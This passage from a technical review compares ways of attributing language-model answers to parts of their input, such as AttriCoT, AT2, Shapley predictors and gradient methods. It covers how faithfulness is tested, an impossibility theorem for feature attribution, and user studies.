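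Enouen and colleagues tested the document scores by using them to re-sort search results. On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, the area under the recall curve rose from 84.2 to 88.5. Sorting by attention weights gave 88.4, so the Shapley values were hardly worth the extra computation for this purpose. The result doesn't show which scores were more faithful.

### Reasoning models

A reasoning model may write dozens of steps before it answers, and each step can depend on every earlier one. In *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) explain all the steps with one set of removals. Their method, AttriCoT, removes one unit of the question or the reasoning at a time and runs a scoring pass on the rest. This pass gives the probability of every later step, so each removal shows the unit's effect on all of them. A linear regression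 then produces a table with a score for each pair of steps.

For a question of 5 sentences followed by 60 steps, AttriCoT needs 65 altered texts. Explaining each step separately would need 2,070, because each step has its own set of earlier sentences and steps to remove. The same approach works for any long answer that a user wants to explain sentence by sentence.

Wei and colleagues tested AttriCoT on four open reasoning models and five datasets. They measured how quickly the probability of the text fell as they removed the highest-scoring units. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, AttriCoT did up to 15–30% better, depending on the model, than an existing method that masks one sentence at a time, and up to 70–165% better than asking a language model which steps mattered.

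They also outline a faster version for open models. It runs the full model once, then sets attention weights to zero in a single layer and passes the result through a small network to get new probabilities. Each removal then takes a fraction of the compute of a full pass, but the calculation leaves out most of the effects in other layers.

All these scores describe one reasoning trace. They measure whether a later step becomes less probable when an earlier one is missing, but not whether the model would have reached the same answer another way. Testing that requires generating new traces, which is much slower.

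### Estimating removals from derivatives

Derivatives can also replace removals. *AttriBoT* and the other methods so far still run altered inputs, but *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution* (2026) estimates the effect of replacing each token with an empty one from a single forward and backward pass. If x₀ is the empty token's embedding, the estimate is

sᵢ = gᵢ · (xᵢ − x₀)

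This method is gradient times input with an explicit reference, and makes the same linear assumption. It was designed for reward models, which rate a language model's outputs during training. In tests on reasoning problems, the method's scores made training more efficient. This is evidence that the scores are useful, but it doesn't show that they closely match the effects of real replacements.

Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, correct the straight-line estimate with higher derivatives. They give each unit a weight wᵢ that is 0 when the unit is present and 1 when the model's attention to it is fully blocked. The effect of removing unit i is then

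F(unit i removed) − F(full prompt) = ∂F/∂wᵢ + ½ ∂²F/∂wᵢ² + …

One backward pass gives the first term for all units. For the second term, let H be the table of second derivatives and g a list of independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1. The program can compute the product Hg without building the whole table, and the average of gᵢ · (Hg)ᵢ over many random lists approaches ∂²F/∂wᵢ². Each product Hg contributes to the estimates for all units. The program tests the units with the most uncertain estimates by removing them.

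The number of model calls needed for an error of size ε grows in proportion to √log(1/ε) / ε and does not depend on the number of units. Liaw and colleagues also prove that no method limited to the same kinds of calls can do fundamentally better. The guarantee requires the higher derivatives to shrink quickly enough, and each call takes more computation than a scoring pass because it computes several orders of derivatives.

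The constants are also large. For ε = 1/16 and 99% reliability, the calculation in the proof uses more than 13,000 calls, so plain leave-one-out needs fewer calls for any context with fewer than 13,000 units. Far fewer calls may be enough in practice, but the only experiment used 12 short passages and a 1-billion-parameter model. Liaw and colleagues describe the experiment as a proof of concept and note that testing all 12 removals may be faster.

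### Training a model to predict the scores

A system that has to explain many outputs of the same model can do most of the computation in advance. This is called amortization, because the initial computation is spread over all later explanations. Yang and colleagues, whose measurements showed how unstable Kernel SHAP is, trained a second BERT model to predict Shapley values for a text classifier. They first computed reference scores from 25 random orders for each training text, and the second model learned from these to score every token in a single pass.

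Predicting the scores took less than 50 milliseconds per text, compared with 3.47 seconds for Kernel SHAP with 200 altered inputs on Yelp reviews. The table shows the rank correlation with the reference scores.

| Method | Yelp | MNLI |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel SHAP, 200 altered inputs | 0.24 | 0.35 |
| Kernel SHAP, 2,000 altered inputs | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Trained predictor | 0.61 | 0.42 |
| Trained predictor plus 2 random orders | 0.64 | 0.47 |
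| 2 random orders alone | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Trained predictor plus 5 random orders | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| 5 random orders alone | 0.69 | 0.55 |

The predictor did clearly better than Kernel SHAP with the common setting of 200 altered inputs, but on MNLI it did much worse than Kernel SHAP with 2,000. Adding a few real removals improved its scores, especially for words that were rare in its training data. But with five random orders, the prediction itself contributed little.

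A trained predictor always gives the same scores for the same text, so explaining a text no longer depends on a random seed. The scores still depend on the seed used in training, and predictors trained on the same data with different seeds correlated at about 0.77 with each other.

Yang and colleagues found that about 5,000 Yelp reviews were enough for good results. Computing the reference scores takes 184 seconds per review, or about 255 hours in total on one A100. The predictor would need to explain about 270,000 reviews before it saved any computation overall compared with Kernel SHAP at 200 altered inputs, or about 28,000 compared with Kernel SHAP at 2,000.

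### Learning which attention heads to use

AT2, the attention-based method of Cohen-Wang and colleagues, has much less to learn. A transformer layer computes attention several times in parallel, in units called heads, and some heads show what the model used more accurately than others. In one example, the question was about the length of a player's shortest field goal in a football game. One head gave high weights to the three distances mentioned in the answer, while two others gave high weights to apparently unrelated words, so averaging over all heads mixes the useful weights with the rest.

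AT2 gives each head h in layer l a coefficient θₗₕ and calculates the score of sentence i as

sᵢ = Σ θₗₕ · Aₗₕ(i)

Here Aₗₕ(i) is the head's attention weight on the sentence, summed over the sentence's tokens and averaged over the answer's tokens. For Llama 3 8B, there are 1,024 coefficients.

To learn the coefficients, the program blocks attention to random halves of the input and records the probability of the original answer. It then adjusts the coefficients until the total score of the remaining units correlates as closely as possible with these probabilities. Random errors partly cancel out over 2,000 training examples, so each example needs only 32 removals, far fewer than accurate Shapley values need.

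Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested AT2 on Llama 3.1 8B and Phi-3.5-mini, with 400 examples from each of four datasets. AT2 performed about as well as ContextCite did with many removals, and consistently better than gradient norms or averaged attention. It worked well even on Phi-3.5-mini, where averaged attention did poorly. They also used AT2's scores to select passages from HotpotQA and had the model answer again from those passages alone. This improved the answers more than selecting passages with ContextCite and 32 removals.

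*Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* (Lan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes a simpler attention-based method that needs no training. It takes the strongest attention weight on each input token in every layer and multiplies these weights across layers, so a token scores high only if attention to it stays strong throughout the model. The calculation runs while the model writes its answer, and Lan, Xu and colleagues report 30% lower latency and 22% less memory use than more complex techniques. On 350 SQuAD questions, the method was nearly as faithful as AttnLRP and slightly better at finding the answer words, but the result for answer words used the best generation step for each question, which a real system can't identify in advance.

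### When training pays for itself

Training AT2 costs the 64,000 forward passes counted earlier, and each explanation then costs less than half a pass. If the procedure it replaces takes r passes per explanation, the number of explanations needed to recover the training cost is about

n = 64,000 / (r − 0.5)

With 32 removals per request, n is about 2,000, though the exact number depends on how efficient the alternative is. For example, ContextCite's 32 shortened prompts take only as much compute as 17 full passes.

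| Procedure that AT2 replaces | Scoring passes per explanation | Explanations to recover training |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 39 | 1,700 |
| 32 removals at full length | 32 | 2,000 |
| Leave-one-out, reusing keys and values | 20 | 3,200 |
| ContextCite, 32 altered prompts | 17 | 3,900 |
| Paragraph search, reusing keys and values | 5.5 | 12,700 |

These figures are for total computation. Users wait less with AT2 from the first request, because the training happens before anyone asks for an explanation. An operator may therefore accept two hours of training on an A100 even if the system never produces 2,000 explanations.

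When the operator replaces the model, the training has to be repeated, because the coefficients apply to one model's heads and a new model may have a different number of heads or use them differently. A service that explains 100 answers a day needs 20 days to reach 2,000 explanations. If it changes models every two weeks, AT2 never saves enough computation over 32 removals per request to make up for its training. Frequent changes are an even greater problem for the Shapley predictor, because its reference scores take much more computation.

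New kinds of text are less of a problem. AT2 can learn from general instructions. The Shapley predictor trained on Yelp reviews had a correlation of about 0.50 with the reference scores on film reviews, slightly higher than Kernel SHAP's with 100 altered inputs. Yang and colleagues still advise against using such explanations on a new kind of text without checking them.

Reusing keys and values and searching by paragraph need no retraining, because both methods still test the model in use. A proxy needs no training either, but when the model is replaced, the operator has to recheck how well the proxy's scores match the new model's.

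### Checking predictions against real removals

Proxies and trained predictors estimate how removing part of the input would change the output of the model in use, without measuring the change. Their scores can be wrong with no visible sign of error, so an operator should run exact leave-one-out on a random sample of requests and compare the results.

Sixty requests take about four minutes on an A100 in the running example. If the fast method picks the wrong top sentence in 5% of cases, a sample of 60 has a 95% chance of containing at least one such error. The operator should repeat the comparison after changing the model, the prompt format or the type of document, and include enough requests in each language the system serves.

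A system can also check an individual explanation before displaying it. Suppose a proxy gives sentence 12 the highest score. Removing that sentence and running one scoring pass on the full model takes about 0.1 seconds. If the log-probability of the answer falls from −6.7 to −11.1, the model depended on the sentence. If it falls only to −6.8, either the proxy is wrong or another sentence contains the same information, and the system should run a full perturbation-based explanation instead. To look for important sentences the proxy missed, the system can run a second pass with only the highest-scoring sentences in the context. If the answer's probability falls sharply, something else in the context mattered too.

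## How to test whether an explanation is faithful

One way to check a single explanation is to remove its highest-scoring sentence and score the answer again. Most faithfulness tests do this for hundreds of examples and average the results. The tests differ in which sentences they remove and what they compare.

### Four common measures

Let F be the log-probability of the original answer, as before. The top-k drop removes the k highest-scoring sentences together:

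top-k drop = F(all sentences) − F(all except the top k)

Comprehensiveness is the same comparison, usually made with the probability of the predicted class. Sufficiency keeps only the top sentences and removes the rest:

sufficiency gap = F(all sentences) − F(only the top k)

A good explanation has a large drop and a small gap. Suppose a method picks three of the 40 sentences in the running example, and four scoring passes give these results:

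| Context | Log-probability of the answer |
|---|---|
| All 40 sentences | −6.7 |
| Without the top three | −15.7 |
| Only the top three | −8.2 |
| No sentences | −36.7 |

The whole context contributes 30. Keeping only the three sentences leaves a gap of 1.5, so they preserve 95% of the context's effect. Removing them causes a drop of 9.0, or only 30% of that effect. The method has found enough evidence for the answer, but other sentences must contain much of the same evidence.

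These numbers need a baseline, such as the drop in F from removing three random sentences of similar length. If that drop is 0.4, a drop of 9.0 is far better than chance. For long answers, comparing log-probabilities is also better than comparing probabilities. The answer's probability is about 0.0012 with the full context and nearly zero after a drop of either 4.4 or 9.0, so the two drops look almost the same when measured in probability.

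The fourth measure tests all the scores, including the low ones. It removes random sets of sentences, adds up the scores of the sentences that remain, and checks whether a higher sum goes with a more probable answer. Cohen-Wang and colleagues use this measure under the name linear datamodeling score. Suppose sentences A, B and C have scores of 4, 2 and 1, and the other sentences have scores of 0:

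| Scored sentences kept | Sum of scores | Log-probability | Rank by sum | Rank by log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 6 | −7 | 1 | 1 |
| A and C | 5 | −9 | 2 | 3 |
| B and C | 3 | −8 | 3 | 2 |
| C | 1 | −15 | 4 | 4 |

With n altered prompts and a rank difference of d for each, the rank correlation is

1 − 6 · Σd² / (n · (n² − 1)) = 1 − 6 · 2 / (4 · 15) = 0.8

A value of 1 means the scores predict the order perfectly, and 0 means they don't predict it at all. When sentences interact, even the best possible scores may give a value below 1, because a sum of scores can't represent the interaction.

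### Why removal tests favour removal methods

All four measures remove text and record the effect, which is also how perturbation-based methods calculate their scores. Exact leave-one-out picks the sentence whose removal lowers F the most, so no method can have a larger top-1 drop if the test removes text in the same way. ContextCite fits its scores to the effects of random removals, and the rank correlation tests how well scores predict the effects of such removals.

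Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026) measured this effect in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, comparing AttriBoT and ContextCite with TracLLM and TokenShapley. TracLLM searches long contexts for the parts whose removal matters, and TokenShapley combines Shapley-style values with a comparison of the model's hidden states. The table shows results for Qwen 3 8B on two question-answering datasets.

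| Method | TyDiQA: top-1 drop | TyDiQA: rank correlation | HotpotQA: top-1 drop | HotpotQA: rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttriBoT | 99.75 | 0.94 | 92.24 | 0.85 |
| ContextCite | 61.66 | 0.96 | 45.20 | 0.87 |
| TracLLM | 50.23 | 0.76 | 88.65 | 0.81 |
| TokenShapley | 49.81 | 0.56 | 3.47 | 0.12 |

AttriBoT, which approximates leave-one-out, had the largest top-1 drop on both datasets, and ContextCite had the highest rank correlation on both. Each did best on the measure that resembles its own calculation. On Llama 3 8B, however, ContextCite also had a larger top-1 drop than AttriBoT on both datasets. No method can have a larger top-1 drop than exact leave-one-out, so AttriBoT's approximations or a difference in the set-up probably lowered its result.

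The same problem affects two experiments in which gradients did poorly. One is in *AttriBoT*, which treats exact leave-one-out scores as the correct answer. The gradient baseline is a norm, so it loses the sign that leave-one-out keeps. Its lower accuracy shows that gradient norms are a poor substitute for leave-one-out, but doesn't by itself show that they are unfaithful.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues used the top-5 drop and the rank correlation to compare AT2 with gradient norms. AT2 did better for answers based on documents and on the model's own reasoning. But it learns its coefficients from random removals, so these measures suit it well. Neither experiment included Integrated Gradients or gradient times input.

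The circularity is a problem when researchers use results from these tests to claim that one family of methods is more faithful in general. The tests still suit someone who wants to know what would happen if a sentence were missing, because they measure exactly that.

### Planted evidence

One way to avoid the circularity is to arrange the input so that the experimenter knows what the model must have used. Sydorova, Poerner and Roth (2019), in *Interpretable Question Answering on Knowledge Bases and Text*, did this for a system that fills in a missing name in a sentence, using facts from a database and sentences from the web. For each question, they mixed the real facts with fake ones in four steps:

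1. Take the facts that belong to a different, randomly chosen question.
2. Replace the subjects of those facts with names from the original question, which produces statements such as "eBay is the largest marketplace in the Disney."
3. Check that the model can't answer correctly from the fake facts alone, and draw new ones if it can.
4. Give the model the real and fake facts together, and keep the question only if the answer is correct.

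A method scores a hit if its top-ranked fact is real. The final comparison used 2,661 of the 9,309 test questions.

| Method | Share of hits |
|---|---|
| Removing one fact at a time | 0.97 |
| LIME, 1,000 altered inputs | 0.85 |
| Attention, last of three steps | 0.80 |
| Attention, average of three steps | 0.78 |
| Attention, first step | 0.69 |
| Random fact | 0.55 |

Removing facts one at a time was clearly best, but the test is fairly easy. A random choice is right more than half the time, and any real fact counts as a hit, even one unrelated to the answer. LIME may also have had too few altered inputs, since some questions came with up to 5,500 facts. The comparison included no gradient-based method, and the model was a memory network from before large language models, so the result doesn't show whether gradient-based or perturbation-based methods are better.

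Both families did well on planted evidence in the experiments described earlier. Gradient norms were tested with shortcut words in BERT classifiers and ContextCite with hidden instructions, and these tasks were too different to compare the two families directly.

An engineer can build a similar test for a retrieval system. In the running example, the program could replace "Vienna" with "Linz" in one sentence and remove any others that name the city. If the model now answers "Linz", the altered sentence must be the source, because the model could not have learned this false fact in training. A faithful method should rank that sentence first. If a method does so for 90 of 100 such questions, the standard error of its hit rate is 3 percentage points, which is small enough to detect large differences between methods. But the test covers only answers that depend on a single sentence, and a false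 statement may affect the model differently from a true one.

### Randomised weights and retrained models

Another check replaces the model's learned weights with random numbers. If the explanation stays the same, it can't depend on anything the model learned. Atanasova and colleagues computed explanations for trained and untrained models and compared both with the words human annotators had marked as important. For BERT on sentence pairs, the L2 gradient norm's agreement with the annotators was 0.615 for the trained model and 0.255 for the untrained one. Random scores reached 0.297, so the agreement came from training.

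For an LSTM on film reviews, the same method's explanations had an agreement with people of 0.108 when the model was trained and 0.106 when it was untrained. The trained model had learned little, with an F1 score of only 0.57. Random scores had an agreement of 0.079, so a small advantage over chance can come from the architecture or the text alone.

Comparing a method's scores for a trained and an untrained model can only expose a bad method, because scores that differ may still be wrong for both models.

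A third reply to the circularity is Hase and colleagues' proposal, described earlier, to train the model on texts with missing words. A fall in its output is then more likely to reflect lost information than an unfamiliar input. However, the results describe only the retrained model, and they still favour explanation methods that remove text.

### An early comparison in which gradients won

Perturbation-based methods don't necessarily score best on tests that remove words. Atanasova and colleagues compared them with gradient-based methods on three datasets, made up of sentence pairs, film reviews and tweets. They trained three types of network with five random seeds each. For each method, they masked words from the highest-scoring to the lowest, in steps of 10% from 0% to 100%, and calculated the area under the curve of the model's performance. A smaller area means that performance fell sooner,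 so the method had ranked the important words higher. The table shows the results for BERT.

| Method | Sentence pairs | Film reviews | Tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input, L2 norm | 37.1 | 50.2 | 37.0 |
| Gradient, L2 norm | 38.0 | 49.1 | 39.3 |
| LIME | 48.1 | 59.0 | 42.2 |
| Occlusion | 55.2 | 69.0 | 52.2 |
| Gradient times input, mean | 57.0 | 64.5 | 55.5 |
| Random | 56.1 | 49.3 | 56.5 |

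Gradient norms were the most faithful on sentence pairs and tweets, while occlusion was hardly better than random. This may be partly because occlusion replaced one word at a time with the value zero, whereas the test replaced many words at once with the mask token. A method that scores words by removing them can therefore lose its built-in advantage when the test removes them differently.

How a gradient method combines its numbers mattered as much as the family it belongs to. Averaging the products of gradient and embedding gives the same ranking as the dot product defined earlier, and it did no better than random. Taking the norm of the same products gave the best results on two datasets.

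On film reviews, which averaged 835 tokens, no method clearly beat random scores, and LIME and occlusion did worse. The test set had only 199 reviews, and standard deviations across training seeds were 6 to 14 points for the methods in the table. This study therefore shows an advantage for gradients only on short texts.

Perturbation-based methods did better on a different test, in which Atanasova and colleagues tried to predict the model's confidence from the attribution scores. For BERT on sentence pairs, with all confidence levels equally represented, the average error was 0.136 with LIME, 0.158 with sampled Shapley values, 0.259 with gradient norms and 0.276 with random scores. Their advantage is unsurprising, because LIME and Shapley values are computed from changes in the model's confidence, but it could help users who need to recognise uncertain answers.

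### Controlling how much text each method keeps

Tests can also reward a method for keeping more text. Some tests treat each attribution score as the probability of keeping a token and then measure how much the model's predictions change. A method with high scores throughout keeps most of the text, so the predictions change little. Huang and Chan found that when Llama 3.1 8B classified film reviews, random scores did better on this kind of sufficiency test (0.132) than six established methods (0.032 to 0.089). The random scores kept 80 words on average, compared with 8 to 21 for the established methods.

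Their correction makes every method keep the same expected share of the text, π. It raises all of a method's scores to a power α, chosen so that the new scores average π. For example, suppose four tokens have scores of 0.81, 0.25, 0.09 and 0.01, which average 0.29. To reach a π of 0.45, α has to be 0.5, which changes the scores to 0.9, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1 and keeps their order. They repeated the test for 19 values of π from 0.05 to 0.95 and calculated the area under the resulting curve.

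The table shows the averages for Llama 3.1 70B on five datasets: two of film reviews, one of yes-no questions about a passage and two of longer generated text. Higher is better in both columns.

| Method | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.619 | 0.416 |
| Saliency | 0.603 | 0.385 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.601 | 0.366 |
| Gradient times input | 0.595 | 0.372 |
| Grad-ELLM | 0.593 | 0.420 |
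| Value Zeroing | 0.593 | 0.378 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.590 | 0.370 |
| Random | 0.510 | 0.377 |

On sufficiency, every method beat random scores, and the best and worst methods were 0.03 apart. On comprehensiveness, Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT and gradient times input did slightly worse than random, and Value Zeroing, the only perturbation-based method in the table, did about as well as random. No method dominated on sufficiency for 7- and 8-billion-parameter models either.

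Huang and Chan's own method, Grad-ELLM, had the best average comprehensiveness on all three models. However, they used the same measures to choose how many layers it combines for each dataset and model, an advantage the other methods didn't have.

Most methods beat random scores only when the test kept more than half of the text. Huang and Chan don't know whether this is because the models need the surrounding words to do the task or because the methods put the most important words in the wrong order.

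A second test in the same study shows that the better family of methods can depend on the task. The test removed words in steps of 5%, starting with the highest-scoring, and measured how often the predicted label changed. It then did the reverse, adding words to an empty text. The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B.

| Method | Film reviews: removing (higher is better) | Yes-no questions: removing (higher is better) | Film reviews: adding (lower is better) | Yes-no questions: adding (lower is better) |
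|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency | 0.168 | 0.296 | 0.136 | 0.100 |
| Value Zeroing | 0.262 | 0.249 | 0.083 | 0.190 |
| Random | 0.177 | 0.229 | 0.172 | 0.209 |

The perturbation-based method was clearly better on film reviews, and the gradient-based method was clearly better on questions about a passage. The same was true for Mistral 7B. This is some of the most relevant evidence for question answering, but it may not apply to longer answers explained sentence by sentence, because the answers tested were single words and the units were small.

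### When the model already knows the answer

Removal tests also miss misleading scores when the context repeats what the model learned in training. If the model can answer that the treaty was signed in Vienna without the document, the sentence containing that fact gets a score near zero. The top-k drop doesn't reveal a problem, because removing the sentence has no effect. A user who sees the low score may conclude that the document doesn't support the answer.

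Trinh and colleagues created this situation deliberately. They took 1,987 multiple-choice questions about cybersecurity and paired each with six passages, three from documents they then used to fine-tune the model and three from documents the model never saw. They compared the explanations before and after fine-tuning for Llama 3 8B, Qwen 3 8B and Qwen 3 32B.

With ContextCite, AttriBoT and TracLLM, scores tended to be lower after fine-tuning. The rankings changed too. On a similarity measure that gives the top positions the most weight and equals 1 for identical rankings, the four methods scored between 0.34 and 0.56. By the measure's formula, two random rankings of six passages would average about 0.33, so some of the rankings before and after fine-tuning were hardly more alike than chance.

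Knowledge may not be the only reason. All six passages were selected for relevance to the question, so small changes in the scores could reorder them. Fine-tuning can also change a model in other ways. Repeating the comparison after fine-tuning on unrelated documents would help separate these effects.

Trinh and colleagues also adapted each method to label passages as known from training or new to the model. The best result was 52% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. A user therefore can't tell from a low score whether a passage is irrelevant or repeats what the model already knows.

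Trinh and colleagues argue that a faithful method should give a supporting passage the same score whether or not the model already knows its content. This is debatable, because if the model would have given the same answer without the passage, a score near zero correctly describes what the answer depended on. The score is misleading only if it is read as a measure of whether the passage supports the answer. They cite existing names for these two kinds of attribution, contributive for what influenced the model and corroborative for what supports the statement. A citation in a question-answering system usually needs to be corroborative, which is better tested by separately checking whether the passage implies the answer.

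As an alternative to log-probabilities, they measured whether the model still answered correctly. On Qwen 3 32B, ContextCite's top passage alone restored 57% of the accuracy that the full context had added, but removing it lost only 7%. For TracLLM's top passage, the figures were 86% and 25%. When they combined the two measures, TracLLM did best in seven of nine settings, although it had led neither removal measure on Qwen 3 8B. This test avoids the focus on exact wording, but the circularity remains because the test still removes text.

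The study did not include any gradient-based methods. Gradients probably have a similar weakness, because when a model already gives an answer a probability close to 1, small changes to the sentence that states the answer barely change that probability.

One extra scoring pass, run without the documents, can flag this problem. In the running example, the answer's log-probability is −6.7 with the documents and −36.7 without them, so the documents matter a lot. If it were −8.0 without them, the whole context would contribute only 1.3, and the 40 scores would be shares of a very small effect. The system could then tell the user that the model would probably have given the same answer without the documents.

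### Disagreement and an impossibility result

Two methods may rank sentences differently because at least one of them is wrong, because they compare the input with different alternatives, or because they use too few altered inputs. If they disagree more than repeated runs of the same method do, the engineer has to decide which question the explanation should answer, since a majority vote among methods that define importance differently has no clear meaning.

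Bilodeau and colleagues prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that some questions cannot be answered reliably from attribution scores. Their main theorem covers methods that are complete, meaning the scores add up to the total change in output, and linear, meaning the scores for the sum of two models are the sums of their separate scores. Integrated Gradients and exact Shapley values have both properties.

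An example with one input shows the problem. Let the reference be 0 and the actual input 1, and consider two models:

F₁(x) = x

F₂(x) = 4x − 3x²

F₁ and F₂ both output 0 at the reference and 1 at the input, so a complete method must give the input a score of 1 in both cases. But the slope at the input is 1 for F₁ and −2 for F₂, so a small increase in x raises the output of F₁ and lowers that of F₂. The score alone therefore doesn't show whether a small increase in x will raise or lower the output.

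The theorem extends this to many inputs and to any sufficiently flexible class of models, including ordinary neural networks. Suppose someone uses the scores to decide whether a small increase in a feature would raise the output. In the worst case, the probability of detecting a real increase and the probability of correctly ruling one out add up to at most 1, which is no better than tossing a coin.

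This rules out a general guarantee, but it doesn't show that the scores are useless for every trained model, since the worst case may be rare in practice. The theorem doesn't apply to plain gradients and leave-one-out because they are not complete, although each measures only a narrow kind of effect. Leave-one-out still gives the correct effect of removing a sentence because it measures that effect directly. Integrated Gradients can still divide up the total effect of the context according to its own rule. But it is a mistake to use these scores to predict how the model would react to a different change, such as rewording the sentence.

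Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question and then testing the model on it repeatedly, which can work better than a complex attribution method. If a user wants to know whether a different date in sentence 12 would change the answer, the program can change the date and rerun the model.

### Evidence from users

Faithful scores don't necessarily help people judge a model. Sydorova and colleagues tested this with 25 students, researchers and IT professionals. They trained two versions of their question-answering model, with F1 scores of 40 and 23. In each of 600 tasks, a participant saw a question, the answer both models gave, and the five highest-scoring facts for each model. The participant then chose which list explained the answer better.

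| Choice | Attention | LIME | Removing one fact at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better model, definitely or rather | 19.5% | 23.5% | 16.5% |
| Difficult to say | 31.0% | 47.5% | 73.0% |
| Worse model, definitely or rather | 49.5% | 29.0% | 10.5% |
| Overall score (0.5 means no preference) | 0.386 | 0.476 | 0.524 |

The methods ranked in the same order as in the test with fake facts, which Sydorova and colleagues take as support for that test. The support is weak because even the best method scored barely above 0.5, and its lead over LIME was not statistically significant. Removing facts gave identical lists for both models in 120 of 200 tasks, so participants often had nothing to compare. With attention weights, they preferred the worse model's explanations more than twice as often as the better model's. Some participants also found the database facts hard to read, so how a system displays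 its evidence can limit the value of even a correct explanation.

The methods that agree best with human judgments also differ from those that score best on removal tests. In the comparison by Atanasova and colleagues, gradient norms agreed best with the words annotators had marked. For BERT on sentence pairs, agreement was 0.624 for the norm of gradient times input, 0.537 for occlusion and 0.465 for LIME. On tweets, LIME came second with 0.745, ahead of occlusion and the plain gradient norm.

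For retrieval systems, the most direct evidence comes from a study by Sudhi and colleagues, in which users rated a method with access to the model's internals above the perturbation-based one. But users can't see what the model computed, so their ratings measure only plausibility. To find out whether explanations improve decisions, an operator would have to include some wrong answers and measure how often users catch them with and without the highlights.
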